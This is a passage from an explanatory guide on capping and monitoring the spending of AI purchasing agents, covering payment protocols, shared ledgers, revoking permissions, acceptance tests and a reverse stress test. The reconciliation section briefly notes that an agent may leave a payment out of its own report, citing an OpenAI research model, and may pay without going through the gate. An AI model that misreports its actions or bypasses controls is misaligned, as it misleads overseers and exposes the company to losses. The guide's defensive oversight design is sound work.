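The proof also assumes that agents cannot bypass the gate and that the ledger does not lose or corrupt its records. A company would have to show that its own system meets these assumptions, which is harder than installing the software.

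Zhu and Wang tested the method by checking small models of it and by crashing a prototype at moments when a crash would be hard to handle. They also planted faults, including one that released money after a timeout, and their tests caught these faults. They have not shown that the method works in a company's live payment system, but the problem it addresses does occur in working systems. *Token Budgets*, a paper they cite, documents 63 budget overruns in such systems.

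AESP's 208 tests check that its components behave as designed. Wang also plans to run 1,500 invented requests through it, aiming to block at least 90% of unauthorised requests and at most 5% of legitimate ones, but has not yet published results. About 50 of the planned attacks consist of payments that each obey every limit, such as a rapid series that uses up the daily allowance within minutes. A gate may let these through, so the company must be able to afford losing the whole allowance.

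### What the agent payment protocols check

Several companies have published protocols for payments by agents. Most of these protocols help a merchant or payment company decide whether to trust a particular transaction. The distributor, however, needs to know whether its 20 agents together have any budget left.

| Protocol | What it contributes | What the distributor must still arrange |
|---|---|---|
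| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed mandates tied to the contents of a transaction, and receipts | A running total for all its agents |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | A signed record of what the user authorised | A total that includes payments outside Mastercard |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Proof to merchants that the agent is genuine | Spending limits, in the agent provider's software or its own gate |
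| x402 | A way for an online service to request payment from an agent's crypto wallet | A limit in the wallet, because the service sets the price |

Under AP2, if the price or product changes, the purchase no longer matches the signed mandate. But a genuine mandate can still cause trouble if someone presents it twice. Blackburn and colleagues cite researchers who extended AP2 so that each mandate works only once, to prevent reuse when many requests arrive together. A company adopting AP2 should ask its provider whether its version does this.

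Visa relies on agent providers to enforce the user's instruction, so the limit is only as reliable as the provider's software. Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines is closer to what the distributor needs because it applies the firm's own limits at the point of payment.

### Spending on another payment system

A limit on one payment system usually does not count spending on another. Suppose the gate enforces the $400,000 cap on bank payments and supplier orders. The company then gives its agents a card with a $50,000 limit and a crypto wallet containing $20,000. The agents can now commit $470,000, even though each limit works.

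The gap can exist even within a single protocol. AESP keeps a separate budget for each digital currency on each blockchain and does not convert between them. If an agent may spend $500 a day in a dollar-backed token on one blockchain and $500 a day in the same token on another, it can spend a total of $1,000 a day.

The best solution is a single ledger that every payment method must check. Blackburn and colleagues designed Provable Authority to cover bank transfers, cards and digital currencies, but each one needs its own connection to the ledger. The ledger also has to convert all amounts into one currency. The distributor could value euro orders at, say, 5% above the current exchange rate, so that a small rise in the euro would not push its commitments over the cap.

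A simpler solution is to divide the cap. The distributor could allow $330,000 for bank payments and orders, $50,000 for the card and $20,000 for the wallet. That keeps the total at $400,000 without connecting the systems, but the agents cannot use unused money in the card's share to pay an urgent invoice by bank transfer.

### Withdrawing an agent's permission

Permissions that expire quickly limit how long a forgotten agent can keep spending. Prakash prefers permissions that last less than an hour over a system for cancelling them early. But one of the distributor's agents could reach its daily limit within minutes, so expiry is a useful backstop, but the running balance does more to limit the loss.

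Cancelling a permission may not take effect at once, because a gate may save time by checking a stored copy of the list of valid permissions. If the gate refreshes that copy every 15 minutes, an agent could keep paying for up to 15 minutes after the manager cancels its authority. Blackburn and colleagues accept stored copies for low-risk payments but require a live check for high-risk ones, such as a first payment to a new supplier.

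Some commitments remain after the cancellation. When a person freezes an agent in AESP, the program stops signing the agent's payments and rejects its pending requests. The freeze does not recall payments already signed, money in escrow, or allowances that let others draw funds later. The distributor would have to cancel these separately where it could, along with the agent's logins at suppliers and any permissions the agent had given to helpers.

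The company should wait before giving a frozen agent's unused budget to a replacement, because the old agent may already have sent payments that have not settled. Zhu and Wang first make the recipient reject new requests under the old permission, then settle every payment that may be outstanding. Only the money left after that is safe to reuse.

### Acceptance tests

The distributor should run these tests before its agents handle real money, using test accounts where it can. It should run them again whenever it changes the agents, the gate or a payment provider.

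| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests | Leaves $10,000 under the cap and has all 20 agents request $5,000 at once | Exactly two requests succeed in every run |
| Retries | Cuts the connection after the test bank accepts a payment, restarts the gate and repeats the request | The bank makes one payment, and the money stays reserved until the bank confirms it |
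| Split payments | Submits a $4,500 purchase as three payments of $1,500 to one supplier group | The gate holds the third payment for review |
| Expired permissions | Presents an expired permission, and lets another expire while its payment awaits approval | The gate refuses both payments and releases any reservation |
| Revocation drill | Asks staff to stop a test agent without warning them beforehand | The agent's last transaction falls within the time to stop that the manager assumed |
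| Bank reconciliation | Compares the ledger with records taken directly from the bank | Every payment matches one ledger entry, and staff explain any difference within one working day |
| Reverse stress test | Looks for failures that would let the agents commit more than $400,000 | No single failure is enough |

Timing errors may appear only occasionally, so the tester should repeat the simultaneous requests many times. The distributor could also check the tests themselves by planting a known fault in a copy of its gate, as Zhu and Wang did, and confirming that the tests catch it.

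The split payments should come from different agents and use different payment methods, since a gate that adds up only one agent's bank transfers would miss the total.

Letting a permission expire during a review tests whether the gate rechecks authority just before payment. The tester should also lower an agent's limit while a purchase is in progress, as the buyer did in the Australian framework's server example.

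The revocation drill should take place at an inconvenient time, such as a Saturday night, with a test agent that makes tiny payments. It measures the time from the first payment that staff should have noticed to the last transaction any system accepts. Suppose the manager assumed this would take 60 minutes, but staff take 40 minutes to notice the agent and another 35 to reach someone who can disable it, and the last supplier login stays active for 20 minutes after that. The total is 95 minutes, so the drill fails. If the only control on payments were the $5,000 limit, the extra 35 minutes would raise one agent's maximum payments from $600,000 to $950,000. The company can then speed up its response or recalculate its exposure using the longer time.

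**Reconciliation.** Suppose the ledger shows $314,810 of spending, but the bank shows $319,620. The $4,810 difference equals the carton payment plus its fee, which suggests that the bank made the payment twice. A difference that matches nothing in the ledger might mean that an agent has found a way to pay without going through the gate. Staff should get the records from the bank, because an agent may leave a payment out of its own report, as OpenAI's research model did.

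Bank records do not show goods that agents have ordered but not yet paid for, so the distributor also needs to compare its ledger with suppliers' statements and with card and wallet records.

**The reverse stress test.** An ordinary stress test starts with an event, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, and calculates the loss. A reverse stress test starts with a loss the company could not accept and works back to the events that could cause it. For the distributor, that is any loss above $400,000. The table shows five single failures that could let the purchasing agents commit more than that:

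| Failure | Most the agents could then commit |
|---|---|
| The group cap stops working, but each agent's $40,000 ceiling holds | $800,000 |
| An employee resets the cap without noticing that the agents are faulty | $800,000 |
| A supplier's website accepts $150,000 of orders that the ordering system does not check | $550,000 |
| The company issues a $50,000 card and forgets to include it in the cap | $450,000 |
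| The gate releases ten $5,000 payments after timeouts, and the bank makes them anyway | $450,000 |

The distributor would fail this test. It could fix the first problem by making the gate refuse all payments and orders whenever it cannot reach the ledger. It could require two people to reset the cap, ask the supplier to set a credit limit that counts toward the cap, and refuse to activate a new card until the cap includes it. The retry test should catch the last failure before the agents go live.

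The treasury agent would fail without any control breaking down, because it still has no enforced limit on its positions.
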